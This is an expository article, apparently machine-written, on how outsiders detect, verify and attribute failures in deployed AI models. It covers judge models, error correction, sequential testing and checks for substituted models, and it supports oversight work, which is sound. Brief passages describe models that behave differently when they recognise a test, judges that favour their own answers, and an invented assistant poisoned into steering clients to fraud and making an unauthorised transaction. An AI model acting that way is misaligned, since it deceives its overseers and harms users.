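# Automated Independent Detection and Verification of Failures in Deployed AI Models

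## What counts as a failure, and who can check it

AI models in everyday use sometimes stop working as they should, and the company that built the model does not always notice, or tell anyone when it does. People outside the company (customers, academics, paid assessors, public authorities) therefore look for these failures themselves. They automate much of this work because a popular model produces more answers than anyone could read. Scripts send a model the same questions every day, statistical tests compare the answers, and other AI models grade them.

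A small firm pays for a coding assistant, Larch 3. On Monday, Larch fixes most of the bugs that the firm's programmers give it. On Tuesday, it fixes fewer, edits the wrong files and loses track of what it did ten minutes earlier. The name on the screen hasn't changed, and the developer hasn't announced anything. One programmer has a script that tests Larch on forty old bugs. She runs it, and Larch fixes 22, down from 31 last week.

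Her result is a *detection*, a signal that a failure may have occurred. Larch does not give the same answer every time, so part of the drop could be luck, and an update to one of the firm's libraries could have broken the test. *Verification* means establishing with separate evidence that the failure is real. The programmer tries bugs from outside her script, several times each, and a friend at another company does the same from a different account. Both run the repaired programs to see whether they work. *Attribution* means identifying the component, change or step that caused the failure. The two friends send the same bugs straight to the underlying model, bypassing Larch's software, and the model performs as well as before. The fault is therefore probably in the software around the model, though they cannot tell from outside which part. In a similar real case, Anthropic's *An update on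 recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a decline in the company's coding assistant to three product changes that did not affect the interface for calling the models directly.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines "verification" more broadly, as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. With Larch, the claim to verify is that the assistant has got worse.

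### One name, many parts

The programmer says "Larch", but what answers her is a *deployed system*, which has at least these parts:

- the model's weights, meaning the numbers that training produced;
- the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first word;
- the harness, the software that wraps a model in a product and supplies its prompts, tools, memory and default settings (how long the model reasons before it answers, for instance);
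- filters that block or alter what goes in and what comes out;
- often a store of documents from which the system fetches text to use in its answers;
- the servers, and the software on them that runs the weights.

A fault in any of these looks the same to the user, who gets a poor answer from a model whose name hasn't changed. In August 2025 a botched upgrade of the software that runs the models degraded some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers for 56.5 hours. The blogger Simon Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, thought the episode notable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. Programs that use a model directly reach it through an *endpoint*, the address at which a provider serves a named model to paying users. Testing through an endpoint bypasses the product's harness, but the servers, the settings and perhaps some filters are still between the tester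 and the weights.

Failures are hard to attribute mainly because different causes can produce the same symptoms. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) list poisoned training data, a malicious instruction hidden in the input, a corrupted entry in the document store, and a substituted model as causes that can look alike from outside. They add a possibility that investigators easily forget, that the model worked exactly as built and still produced a harmful answer. Brundage and colleagues call the mistake of judging the whole by a part an "abstraction error". An example would be concluding that Larch is sound because tests of its weights found no fault.

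### Wrong by what standard

Behaviour is a *failure* only if it departs from a stated reference. The reference may be a written specification, such as the developer's published rules for the model or a promised level of service. It may be the system's own earlier behaviour, which the forty old bugs measure. It may also be a fact (such as the correct dose of a drug), a law, or what the user asked for.

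Whether a system counts as failing can depend on the reference it is judged against. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than other defendants. The developer replied that the tool was calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Vadlamani and colleagues tested both claims with an auditing program and found that each held under its own definition of fairness, so more data would not have settled the dispute.

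References also conflict on a smaller scale. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's booking policy during a standard test of customer-service agents. The model "failed" the test as written but got the customer a better result. A checker would record a failure if judging by the written test, but not if judging by the customer's request.

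Software testers call the problem of deciding whether an observed result is correct the *oracle problem*. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) argue that it is especially acute for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Ordinary software has one right output for a given input, but an agent may answer the same request differently on each run, and several of the answers may be acceptable. A checker therefore has to judge a range of outputs.

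It is therefore important to say what kind of problem has occurred. A single wrong output is one answer that violates a reference, and every system now in use produces some. A raised failure rate means that wrong answers have become more frequent, which a single answer cannot show. A change in behaviour is any shift in the distribution of outputs, for better or worse. For example, Larch might start to write longer comments and still fix as many bugs. An outsider can look for change by comparing two sets of answers, without an oracle. But a change is a failure only if someone promised that the system would stay the same, and a system that has been wrong since its launch may show no change.

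Detecting a fall in performance can take a larger sample than intuition suggests. The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a change of a given size when the change has occurred. Suppose Larch's success rate falls from 80 to 70 per cent. A conventional one-sided test that accepts a 5 per cent risk of false alarm has a power of about 30 per cent with fifty bugs before the fall and fifty after, and about 95 per cent with four hundred on each side.

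### Why tests before release are not enough

Testing a model before release is not enough, and *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives two main reasons. The first is that a system can behave differently, sometimes very differently, when given the same input. In an example from Anthropic's guide to testing agents, an agent that succeeds on 75 per cent of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42 per cent of the time. One successful test before release is therefore weak evidence that the agent will work for later customers.

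The other reason is that developers mostly run these tests under controlled conditions, which leave out the variety of real use. Rao and colleagues add that some models can distinguish a test from ordinary use and so may behave differently in each. Brundage and colleagues also warn that changes after release to the model, the surrounding software or users' habits can make an accurate audit finding misleading within days or weeks.

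NIST calls the remedy *post-deployment monitoring*. Rao and colleagues define "post-deployment" as the period after a system has gone into at least partial working operation, and "monitoring" as any type of measurement, continuous or not. They limit it to the system and the components that interact with it directly, which excludes AI's effect on the wider economy, for example. From 87 papers and three workshops, they identified six things to monitor: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure gives consistent service, how people and the system interact, security, compliance with rules, and large-scale effects. The workshops also identified many obstacles, from missing standards to cost. The definition covers both a developer's engineers watching their own servers and the programmer with her forty bugs, though they can see very different amounts.

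### Who can look, and how far in

*Black-box access* means only sending inputs and seeing outputs. *Grey-box access* adds some internal signal, such as the probabilities the model gave to the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its answer. *White-box access* includes the weights and internal computations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses similar definitions. Dehghantanha and Homayoun, however, use "grey-box" for a business that holds the logs and prompts of its own product but not the model inside it. Such a business may have every log but no token probabilities, so "black-box access to the model plus its own records" is a clearer description.

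The table follows the lists by Vadlamani and colleagues and by Dehghantanha and Homayoun, with access restated in these terms. A *transcript* is the record of an interaction with a model, including any tool calls the model made.

| Who checks | Usual access | What they can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | White-box | Weights, training data, server logs, internal tests |
| Deploying business | Black-box, plus its own records | Its prompts, transcripts, document store and tool settings |
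| Paid assessor | Set by contract, often grey-box | Documentation, and tests under controlled access |
| Regulator | Varies with its legal powers | Records it can demand; otherwise outputs that others report |
| Outside researcher | Black-box | Answers to questions of the researcher's choosing |
| User | Black-box | The user's own conversations |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun use an invented incident to show how the differences affect an investigation. A financial firm's AI assistant starts to steer clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The developer has the training data, so it can link the behaviour to poisoned examples and state the cause with high confidence. The firm replays its logs and finds that a suspicious entry in its document store does not reproduce the behaviour on its own, which supports a medium-confidence conclusion. The regulator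 can show that the assistant's outputs were systematically harmful but cannot tell whether the fault lay in the model or its inputs. It also learns that the developer has since updated the model, so the version that caused the harm is no longer available to test.

The incident is a thought experiment, and its confidence grades are the authors' judgement, not measurements. Still, it is plausible that lack of access limits attribution more than detection or verification. The regulator in the story could detect and verify the harm from outputs alone, if someone had kept them. White-box access does not guarantee attribution either. Dehghantanha and Homayoun caution that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate in large models and should count as indicators, not proof.

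Vadlamani and colleagues say regulators have more than black-box access, while Dehghantanha and Homayoun say they start with almost no access. The two sources are probably describing different stages, since even a regulator with strong legal powers has to learn of an incident before it can ask for the records.

### Two senses of "independent"

An independent checker, in the ordinary sense, is one that the system's developer does not control. More independent checkers tend to have less access. Users and academics are independent but see only outputs. Paid assessors see more, but Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. Their proposed safeguards include mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off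 periods for staff who move between developers and auditors.

Outsiders who must grade thousands of answers usually use a *judge model*, a language model that grades or classifies another system's outputs. Any such detector can be measured by its *sensitivity*, the share of real failures it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of acceptable outputs it leaves unflagged. When failures are rare, most flags can be wrong even if both measures are high. If 20 of 1,000 answers are failures, a judge with 90 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity flags 18 of the failures and 49 of the 980 acceptable answers, so nearly three in four flags are false. A flag therefore counts as detection but not yet as verification.

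Asking a second judge model to confirm the first helps only if the two make different mistakes, and models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. A judge that shares a model's mistake marks that mistake as correct. The paper also found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. An academic with no ties to a developer can therefore still lose statistical independence by using that developer's model as the judge.

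Larger panels do not cure this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how one sentence relates to another (whether it follows, contradicts or neither) and compared them with the majority view of 100 people per item. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of independent votes that the panel is worth is

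$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

Nine judges with a measured correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. The panel's majority was right on 72.0 per cent of items and the best single judge on 71.8 per cent, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94 per cent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven. A third of the items were those on which people disagreed most, and the majority human view is an unreliable standard for such items. But a very different task, choosing the better of two answers, gave almost the same figure, 2.0. Using a different type of judge does not obviously help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with two so-called decision models and found that errors were correlated across the two types, though two decision models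 are too few to generalise from.

Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pairing of judge and model against answers whose correctness is already known. Where possible, checking the result without a model is better still. For example, an agent may end its transcript with "Your flight has been booked", but under Anthropic's guide, the booking counts as made only if the reservation exists in the airline's database.

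## What statistics allow an outsider to conclude

When an outsider runs a judge model over thousands of a system's answers, most of the flagged answers can be false alarms if failures are rare. The outsider can still use statistics to estimate how often the system fails and whether it has got worse.

### Rare failures

Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 fails and that a judge has 95 per cent sensitivity and specificity. Among 100,000 conversations, the judge flags 95 of the 100 failures. It also flags 5 per cent of the 99,900 acceptable conversations, which makes 4,995 false alarms, so under 2 per cent of its flags are real failures.

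A more sensitive judge would barely help, since it could add at most five real flags. Specificity matters far more, and this judge would need a specificity of about 99.9 per cent for half of its flags to be real.

The flags still save labour, because someone who reads only flagged conversations finds a failure about once in 54, compared with once in 1,000 when reading at random. If a second judge with the same error rates checked only the flagged conversations, and its errors were independent of the first judge's, about 340 flags would remain, of which 90 would be real failures. If it repeated half of the first judge's false alarms, nearly 2,600 flags would remain and only 3.5 per cent would be real.

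Reading every flagged conversation gives a minimum number of failures but not a failure rate. The five failures that the judge missed are among the 94,910 unflagged conversations, and a random sample of 1,000 of those would probably contain none of them.

### From flagged rate to failure rate

Often the outsider cares less about single cases than about how often the system fails. The share of flagged answers is a poor estimate of this, but anyone who knows the judge's error rates can correct it. Let $\theta$ be the true failure rate, $f$ the flagged share, $Se$ the sensitivity and $Sp$ the specificity. Flags come from real failures that the judge catches and from acceptable answers that it flags by mistake:

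$$f = Se\,\theta + (1-Sp)(1-\theta).$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\theta = \frac{f + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula in this way and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. If a judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.95 flags 6 per cent of answers, the estimated failure rate is 0.01/0.85, or 1.2 per cent. If the specificity is one percentage point lower, at 0.94, the estimate falls to zero, because false alarms alone would account for every flag.

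Uncorrected rates also make systems look more alike than they are. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect judge overstates a rate when the true rate is low and understates it when the true rate is high. For the judge just described the crossover is at one third, so a good system's failure rate comes out too high and a very bad system's too low. (Lee and colleagues count a correct answer as the positive result, so their "sensitivity" is the specificity of a judge that looks for failures.)

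They also give a confidence interval for the corrected rate. It rests on the approximate variance

$$\frac{\dfrac{f(1-f)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}{(Se+Sp-1)^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of answers the judge graded, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of acceptable and failed answers that people labelled by hand to measure the judge. Suppose the judge graded 100,000 answers, and people labelled 500 acceptable answers and 100 failures. The 95 per cent interval around the estimate of 1.2 per cent then runs from zero to about 3.4 per cent. Almost all of that width comes from the middle term, the uncertainty about specificity, so grading another million answers would not help. Narrowing the interval to half a point on either side would take about 11,600 hand-labelled acceptable answers. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set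 first, about ten answers of each kind, and using it to decide which kind to label more of. When failures are rare, that is nearly always the acceptable ones.

According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when its denominator, $Se + Sp - 1$, is small. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6, the denominator is 0.2, and any error in the flagged share is multiplied by five.

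*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the formula to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper raise similar points. GPT-5.4 classified 65,704 pairs of points as similar or not. On 164 hand-labelled pairs, it had correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others. Three mistakes in 94 are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 0.7 to 9 per cent. The paper's intervals take this uncertainty in the error rates into account. Such a margin may be tolerable when estimating something common, but it would be too wide for a failure that occurs once in a hundred answers.

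The correction also depends on the judge being as accurate on the new answers as it was on the labelled ones. The proportion of failures can differ between the two sets, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer this formula when the labelled answers come from a different period or product. But if a new model's wrong answers are more persuasive than the old one's, the judge's sensitivity falls and the earlier estimate of it no longer applies. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a method that allows the judge's error rates to differ between kinds of output.

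### What a small hand-labelled sample can buy

Another approach is to hand-label a random sample of the very answers under study. *Prediction-powered inference* combines such a sample with the judge's verdicts on everything else. In its refined form, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* sets beside the Rogan-Gladen formula, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \bar y_{\text{hand}} + \lambda\,(f_{\text{all}} - f_{\text{hand}}).$$

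Here $\bar y_{\text{hand}}$ is the failure rate that people found in the sample, $f_{\text{hand}}$ is the share of that sample the judge flagged, and $f_{\text{all}}$ is the share of the other answers it flagged. If the judge flagged more of the sample than of the rest, the sample probably had a higher failure rate, so the formula lowers the estimate. The weight $\lambda$ reflects how closely the judge's verdicts correlate with the human ones.

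Suppose the same judge flags 6 per cent of 100,000 answers. People label 1,000 of them at random and find 13 failures, while the judge flagged 64 of that thousand. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is $1.3 + (6.0 - 6.4) = 0.9$ per cent. The best weight for this judge is only about 0.18, which gives 1.2 per cent. At a true rate near 1.2 per cent, the hand labels alone have a margin of about 0.67 points. Using $\lambda = 1$ would double that margin, and the best weight reduces it only to 0.62, so the judge's 100,000 verdicts add about as much information as 175 more hand labels.

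The example is typical of a general limit. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, measured the value of a judge by the factor by which it multiplies the hand-labelled sample. They proved that no unbiased method of this type can exceed

$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. They then proved that $\rho^2$ is at most one half whenever the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the tested model succeeds (and at least half the time). The factor is then at most two, however many answers the judge grades. The judge in the example is right about 95 per cent of the time and the system succeeds about 98.8 per cent of the time, so the theorem applies. A script that marked every answer acceptable would agree with the truth more often than that judge does, which gives some intuition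 for why a high agreement rate can carry so little information.

In experiments, the gains were often even smaller. Dorner and colleagues tested several models as judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GPT-4 as a judge on MT-Bench, where experts had compared chatbots' answers. The factor stayed below two except when the leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped, but pushed the factor above two for only one other model, and only slightly.

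High agreement does not guarantee a correct ranking of models either. A judge that agrees with the truth 95 per cent of the time may overrate one model by five points and underrate another by five. In the worst case, then, the ranking of two models is certain to be correct only if they differ by more than ten points, and leading models usually differ by much less.

The models in these experiments are old, but the theorem does not depend on their age. It does assume that judging a task is about as hard as doing it. Where checking is much easier, the judge can be right far more often than the tested model, and the factor-two limit no longer holds. Dorner and colleagues also exempt specialised judges with plenty of training data. An outsider who must use a cheap general model to grade a stronger one has neither advantage and should budget for hand labels.

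The two corrections require different amounts of labeling from someone who monitors several services. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, one measurement of a judge's sensitivity and specificity can be used for many models, provided that the judge errs at the same rates on all of them. Prediction-powered inference needs new labels for each model but does not require the error rates to be the same.

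### How many tests are enough

Suppose a provider's records put the failure rate of its service at 2 per cent, and an outsider wants to know whether it has risen to 3 per cent. In $n$ independent tests, the observed share of failures varies by chance with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. A two-sided test at the 5 per cent level raises an alarm when the observed share lies more than 1.96 standard deviations from the baseline $p_0$. To catch a rise to $p_1$ with 80 per cent power, the alarm line must lie 0.84 standard deviations below $p_1$. Setting the two positions equal gives

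$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2.$$

With $p_0 = 0.02$ and $p_1 = 0.03$, the number of tests is about 1,750. By the same reasoning, it grows quickly under less favorable conditions.

| What the outsider wants to detect | Tests needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 2% to 3%, baseline known, perfect grading | about 1,750 |
| 2% to 2.5%, baseline known, perfect grading | about 6,600 |
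| 2% to 3%, baseline also measured by testing | about 3,800 before and 3,800 after |
| 2% to 3%, baseline known, judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.95 | about 7,000 |

In the last case, the outsider can compare the flagged rates without correcting them, as long as the judge has not changed. The judge flags 6.7 per cent of answers before the rise and 7.55 per cent after it. But false alarms make this difference smaller than the true one and add noise.

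All these figures are for independent tests, and repeated runs of the same question are not independent. The programmer with forty old bugs could run each one fifty times and have 2,000 results. All of them count if she only wants to know whether Larch has got worse at those forty bugs, but they count for much less if she wants to draw conclusions about bugs in general. The formula that Kohli applied to panels of judges can be used to calculate how much less, with repeats in place of judges. At a correlation of 0.3 between runs on the same bug, her 2,000 results are equivalent to about 127 independent ones.

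Tests that find no failures also give only an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5 per cent when $p$ is about $3/n$. Zero failures in $n$ tests therefore show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the rate is below about $3/n$. It takes 300 tests without a failure to show that the rate is below 1 per cent, and 3,000 to show that it is below one in 1,000. If a judge that detects 60 per cent of failures graded the tests and flagged none, the bound is about $5/n$. These bounds apply only to the kind of conversation that the tests sample.

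By the same rule, a specificity of 99.9 per cent is hard to establish, because people would have to label 3,000 acceptable answers and find that the judge had flagged none of them.

### Looking every day

Outsiders who monitor a live service usually test it repeatedly, by running a daily benchmark or comparing today's outputs with last month's, and each test is another chance of a false alarm. If the service never changes and an outsider runs 30 independent daily tests at the 5 per cent significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or 79 per cent, so a complaint that "the model got worse on the 14th" may be based only on a false alarm.

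The outsider can divide the 5 per cent by 30 and test each day at the 0.17 per cent level. In the example above, each day's test would then need about 3,400 runs instead of 1,750 for the same power. The outsider must also decide in advance how many days to watch. If the outsider instead pools the data, runs an ordinary test on the running total each day, and stops at the first significant result, they will eventually get one even when nothing has changed.

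*Testing by betting* allows continuous looking. The checker starts with an imaginary £1 and bets against the claim that the service fails at most 2 per cent of the time. Each failure multiplies the money by 1.5 (0.03/0.02), and each success multiplies it by about 0.99 (0.97/0.98). If the failure rate is exactly 2 per cent, the average multiplier is

$$0.02 \times \frac{0.03}{0.02} + 0.98 \times \frac{0.97}{0.98} = 1,$$

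so the game is fair. If the rate is lower, the checker loses on average. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that in such a game the chance of *ever* reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. The checker can therefore look after every test, stop whenever they like, and raise an alarm at £20 with a total false-alarm risk of at most 5 per cent.

The money in hand is an *e-value*, meaning any non-negative quantity whose average is at most 1 if the claim under test is true. If the failure rate is 3 per cent, this bet reaches £20 after about 1,400 tests on average. If the rate is 6 per cent, it takes about 220. A fixed-length test designed to detect a rise from 2 to 3 per cent also needs about 1,400 tests, but it must run all of them even when the service is failing badly.

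This suits an auditor who does not know at the start how much testing the budget or the provider will allow. The auditor can publish the betting rule beforehand, and anyone with the results can recompute the winnings. Some post-election audits use tests from the same family to decide after each batch of ballots whether to keep counting. Separate checkers can also pool their evidence. If two people run independent tests and each turns £1 into £5, they can multiply their e-values to get 25, which is past the threshold although neither test reached it alone. If their data may overlap, they can average their e-values but not multiply them.

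In long-term monitoring, betting can be slow to detect a new fault because the bet gradually loses money while the service works well. After 5,000 tests at a 2 per cent failure rate, a typical balance is far below a penny, and the bet must win back its losses before it can signal a fault that starts then. Checkers can react faster by opening fresh bets at regular intervals, but this replaces the lifetime guarantee with control over how often false alarms occur.

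### When the judge shares the model's mistakes

All the corrections so far need the judge's real error rates on the system under test. These can be higher than its error rates on other material, because the same things tend to be hard for different models.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, defines a measure of this for software, where one model writes code and another checks it. The *coincident-failure ratio* is

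$$R = \frac{P_{\text{escape}}}{P_{\text{emit}} \times P_{\text{miss}}}.$$

$P_{\text{emit}}$ is the rate at which the first model makes errors on a set of test cases, $P_{\text{miss}}$ is the rate at which the checker misses errors planted from some other source, and $P_{\text{escape}}$ is the rate at which the first model errs and the checker misses it. The ratio $R = P_{\text{escape}} / (P_{\text{emit}} \, P_{\text{miss}})$ is 1 if the two fail independently. Suppose the first model errs on 10 per cent of cases and the checker misses 20 per cent of planted errors. If their failures were independent, 2 per cent of cases would contain an undetected error. If the true figure is 5 per cent, $R$ is 2.5, and the checker misses half of this model's errors instead of a fifth.

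Measuring a judge's sensitivity on planted errors is convenient, but it can make the correction formula underestimate the failure rate. For example, if a judge with a specificity of 0.95 flags 9.5 per cent of cases, an outsider who uses the sensitivity measured on planted errors, 0.80, will estimate a failure rate of 6 per cent when the true rate is 10 per cent.

Ghanem takes the idea from work that predates language models. Eckhardt and Lee wrote the escape rate as the product of the two separate rates plus a covariance, which is positive when the same inputs are hard for both parties. Knight and Leveson found this effect in 27 programs that people had written independently to the same specification. Ghanem argues that two AI models have more in common than two programmers, since even rival companies train on much of the same public text and code. He cites two 2026 replications of the Knight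 and Leveson experiment with coding agents, both of which found substantial shared failure. His claim that builders, defenders and testers all fail together remains a hypothesis, since nobody has measured all three at once.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) supports Kim and colleagues' finding that language models in general often choose the same wrong answer. The study measured agreement on mistakes after allowing for chance and, according to Ghanem's summary, found that errors become more correlated as models become more capable. If the trend has continued, a more capable judge is more accurate than the one it replaces but not necessarily more independent.

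Models used as judges may also recognise and favour their own answers, as Panickssery and colleagues found in a study that Ghanem cites. In medicine, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that judges rank answers from their own exact model higher than other judges do. That study had no doctors' ratings for comparison, so some of those answers may really have been better.

Some of a judge's apparent favouritism towards its own answers comes from incompetence. A judge that cannot solve a problem may pick its own wrong answer over a correct one, but it might pick another model's wrong answer just as readily. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separates incompetence from favouritism by comparing a judge's preference for its own answers with its preference for answers from models of similar ability. On a set of mathematics problems, this adjustment removed nearly all of the measured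 self-preference on average, though Qwen2.5-72B still had a preference of 20 per cent, down from 54. On MMLU, most of the 11 models still favoured their own answers.

The direction of the bias also varies between judges. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found almost no bias in DeepSeek-V3-0324 and a marked bias in Claude Sonnet 4.5 against its own answers, with no significant link between a model's overall quality and its bias. In tests of child safety, *CAREBench* (2026) found no strong tendency for judges to report fewer failures in their own model family. Self-preference therefore seems to be real but specific to the judge and the task, so a checker cannot assume its size or direction. A judge that favours one model also errs at a different rate on that model's answers, which violates the condition for reusing one calibration across several services.

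Hiding the author's name from the judge is a weak remedy. In the medical study, *revealing* the names slightly reduced the bias in ranking, so judges evidently do not need a label to prefer their own work. Ghanem recommends measuring $R$ for each pair of models and, where possible, using checks of a different kind, such as programs that analyse code by fixed rules or mathematical proofs that the code meets its specification. These checks do not share a language model's blind spots for the faults they cover, but they cannot detect a mistake in the specification itself. For example, if a shop's written refund policy contains an error, a script that compares a chatbot's answers with the policy will pass every answer that repeats the error.

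## Experiments on detecting a changed or substituted model

A failure rate that an outsider measures in March is useful in May only if the model's name still refers to the same weights, prompts, filters and servers. Companies change all of these without changing the name, and a host may serve a cheaper model than the one it advertises. Several research groups have therefore built tests to detect whether the system behind a name has changed, and tried them on models they had deliberately altered.

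### What a model's name refers to

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) calls the missing property *referential stability*. A name is stable over some context, such as a period, a region or a group of users, if every request that uses the name in that context reaches the same configuration. Engineers built this property into ordinary software. For example, a security warning about version 1.4.2 of a program concerns one file, and anyone can check whether they have that file by computing its hash (a short code that changes if any part of the file changes).

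A claim about a hosted model can correctly describe how one configuration behaved, but later requests under the same name may reach a different configuration. A researcher who fails to reproduce a published result therefore cannot tell whether the original was wrong, the methods differed or the model changed. An auditor who tested a model before its release cannot tell whether the public received the same one. A customer who rents an open model from a cheaper host cannot assume that safety tests of the original still apply.

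OpenAI supplies the most detailed label of this kind. Its older interface returns a code called `system_fingerprint` with each answer, which the company says identifies the configuration that served the request. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes, 11,600 for each of six model names. They sent the same prompt each time from one account, with a fixed random seed and the temperature (which controls how randomly each token is chosen) set to zero, so that only OpenAI's side could vary.

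Answers from the dated name gpt-4o-2024-08-06 came with 129 different codes, although the code should have stayed the same if the name led to one fixed configuration. The most common code came with only about a tenth of the answers. The most stable name, gpt-4o-2024-05-13, had 37 codes, and gpt-4.1 had 223.

The codes do carry some information. The undated name gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 codes with the August 2024 version, the one that OpenAI's documentation says it points to, while the May and November versions shared no code with any other name. But OpenAI does not publish what goes into a code, and a new one could mean new weights or just a different set of processors. The experiment shows that the codes cannot serve as a fixed reference, but it does not show how much the model's behaviour changed. Outsiders have to examine the outputs to learn that. OpenAI has also marked the field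 as deprecated and left it out of its newer interface.

### The hypothesis that nothing has changed

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the question into a standard statistical problem. Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a reference system gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $Q(y \mid x)$ the same probability for the system under test. The hypothesis that nothing has changed is

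$$H_0:\; P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and } y.$$

The reference can be the same endpoint last month, which tests for change over time, or a copy of published weights, which tests whether a host serves the model it advertises. Neither comparison needs a judge model. The hypothesis that the two systems are the same is false if they differ on even one prompt, so no finite set of prompts can prove it. A test that finds no difference may have used too few answers or the wrong prompts.

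Several of the tests control false alarms by shuffling. The checker computes a distance between the old answers and the new ones, then pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and computes the distance again, perhaps a thousand times. If nothing has changed, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, so the real distance should be similar to the shuffled ones. The checker rejects the hypothesis of no change at the 5 per cent level if the real distance is larger than 95 per cent of the shuffled distances.

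The methods differ mainly in what they compare, which decides how much access they need and how many requests they send.

| Method | What it compares | Access | Requests per check, as tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Whole answers, several per prompt | Black-box | 250 |
| Rank-based uniformity test | One answer per prompt, against many from a trusted copy | Black-box, plus a copy of the weights | 100 |
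| Token-probability tracking | The probabilities of the first token | Grey-box | 10 |
| Border Input tracking (B3IT) | The first token, on prompts where two tokens tie | Black-box | 15, after a one-off search |

### Comparing whole answers

Model Equality Testing measures how alike two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same token. The distance between two systems is then

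$$\overline{k}_{PP} + \overline{k}_{QQ} - 2\,\overline{k}_{PQ},$$

where $\overline{k}_{PP}$ and $\overline{k}_{QQ}$ are the average likeness of two answers from the same system and $\overline{k}_{PQ}$ is the average likeness of two answers from different systems. If the systems are identical, all three averages agree and the distance is zero, apart from chance.

Gao and colleagues tried this on models that they had altered in known ways. They *quantized* some, storing the weights at lower numerical precision to reduce running costs. They added a watermark to others, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. The prompts asked the model to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages. With about ten answers of up to 50 tokens per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent. Swapping in a completely different model was easier to detect, with a power of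 100 per cent except between closely related Llama models, where it was about 75 per cent.

They then tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed significantly from those of the weights Meta had released, and some differed more than an entirely different model's answers would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar, but sending 250 requests an hour to every endpoint would soon become expensive. A provider can also easily notice a customer who sends the same prompt ten times.

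The *rank-based uniformity test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*) sends each prompt to the service only once. The checker must be able to run a trusted copy of the model, which limits the method to models with published weights. For each prompt, the checker generates 100 answers with the trusted copy and gets one from the service. The checker then scores how unusual each answer is for the trusted copy by finding each token's rank in the copy's list of likely next tokens, taking the logarithm of each rank, and averaging over the answer.

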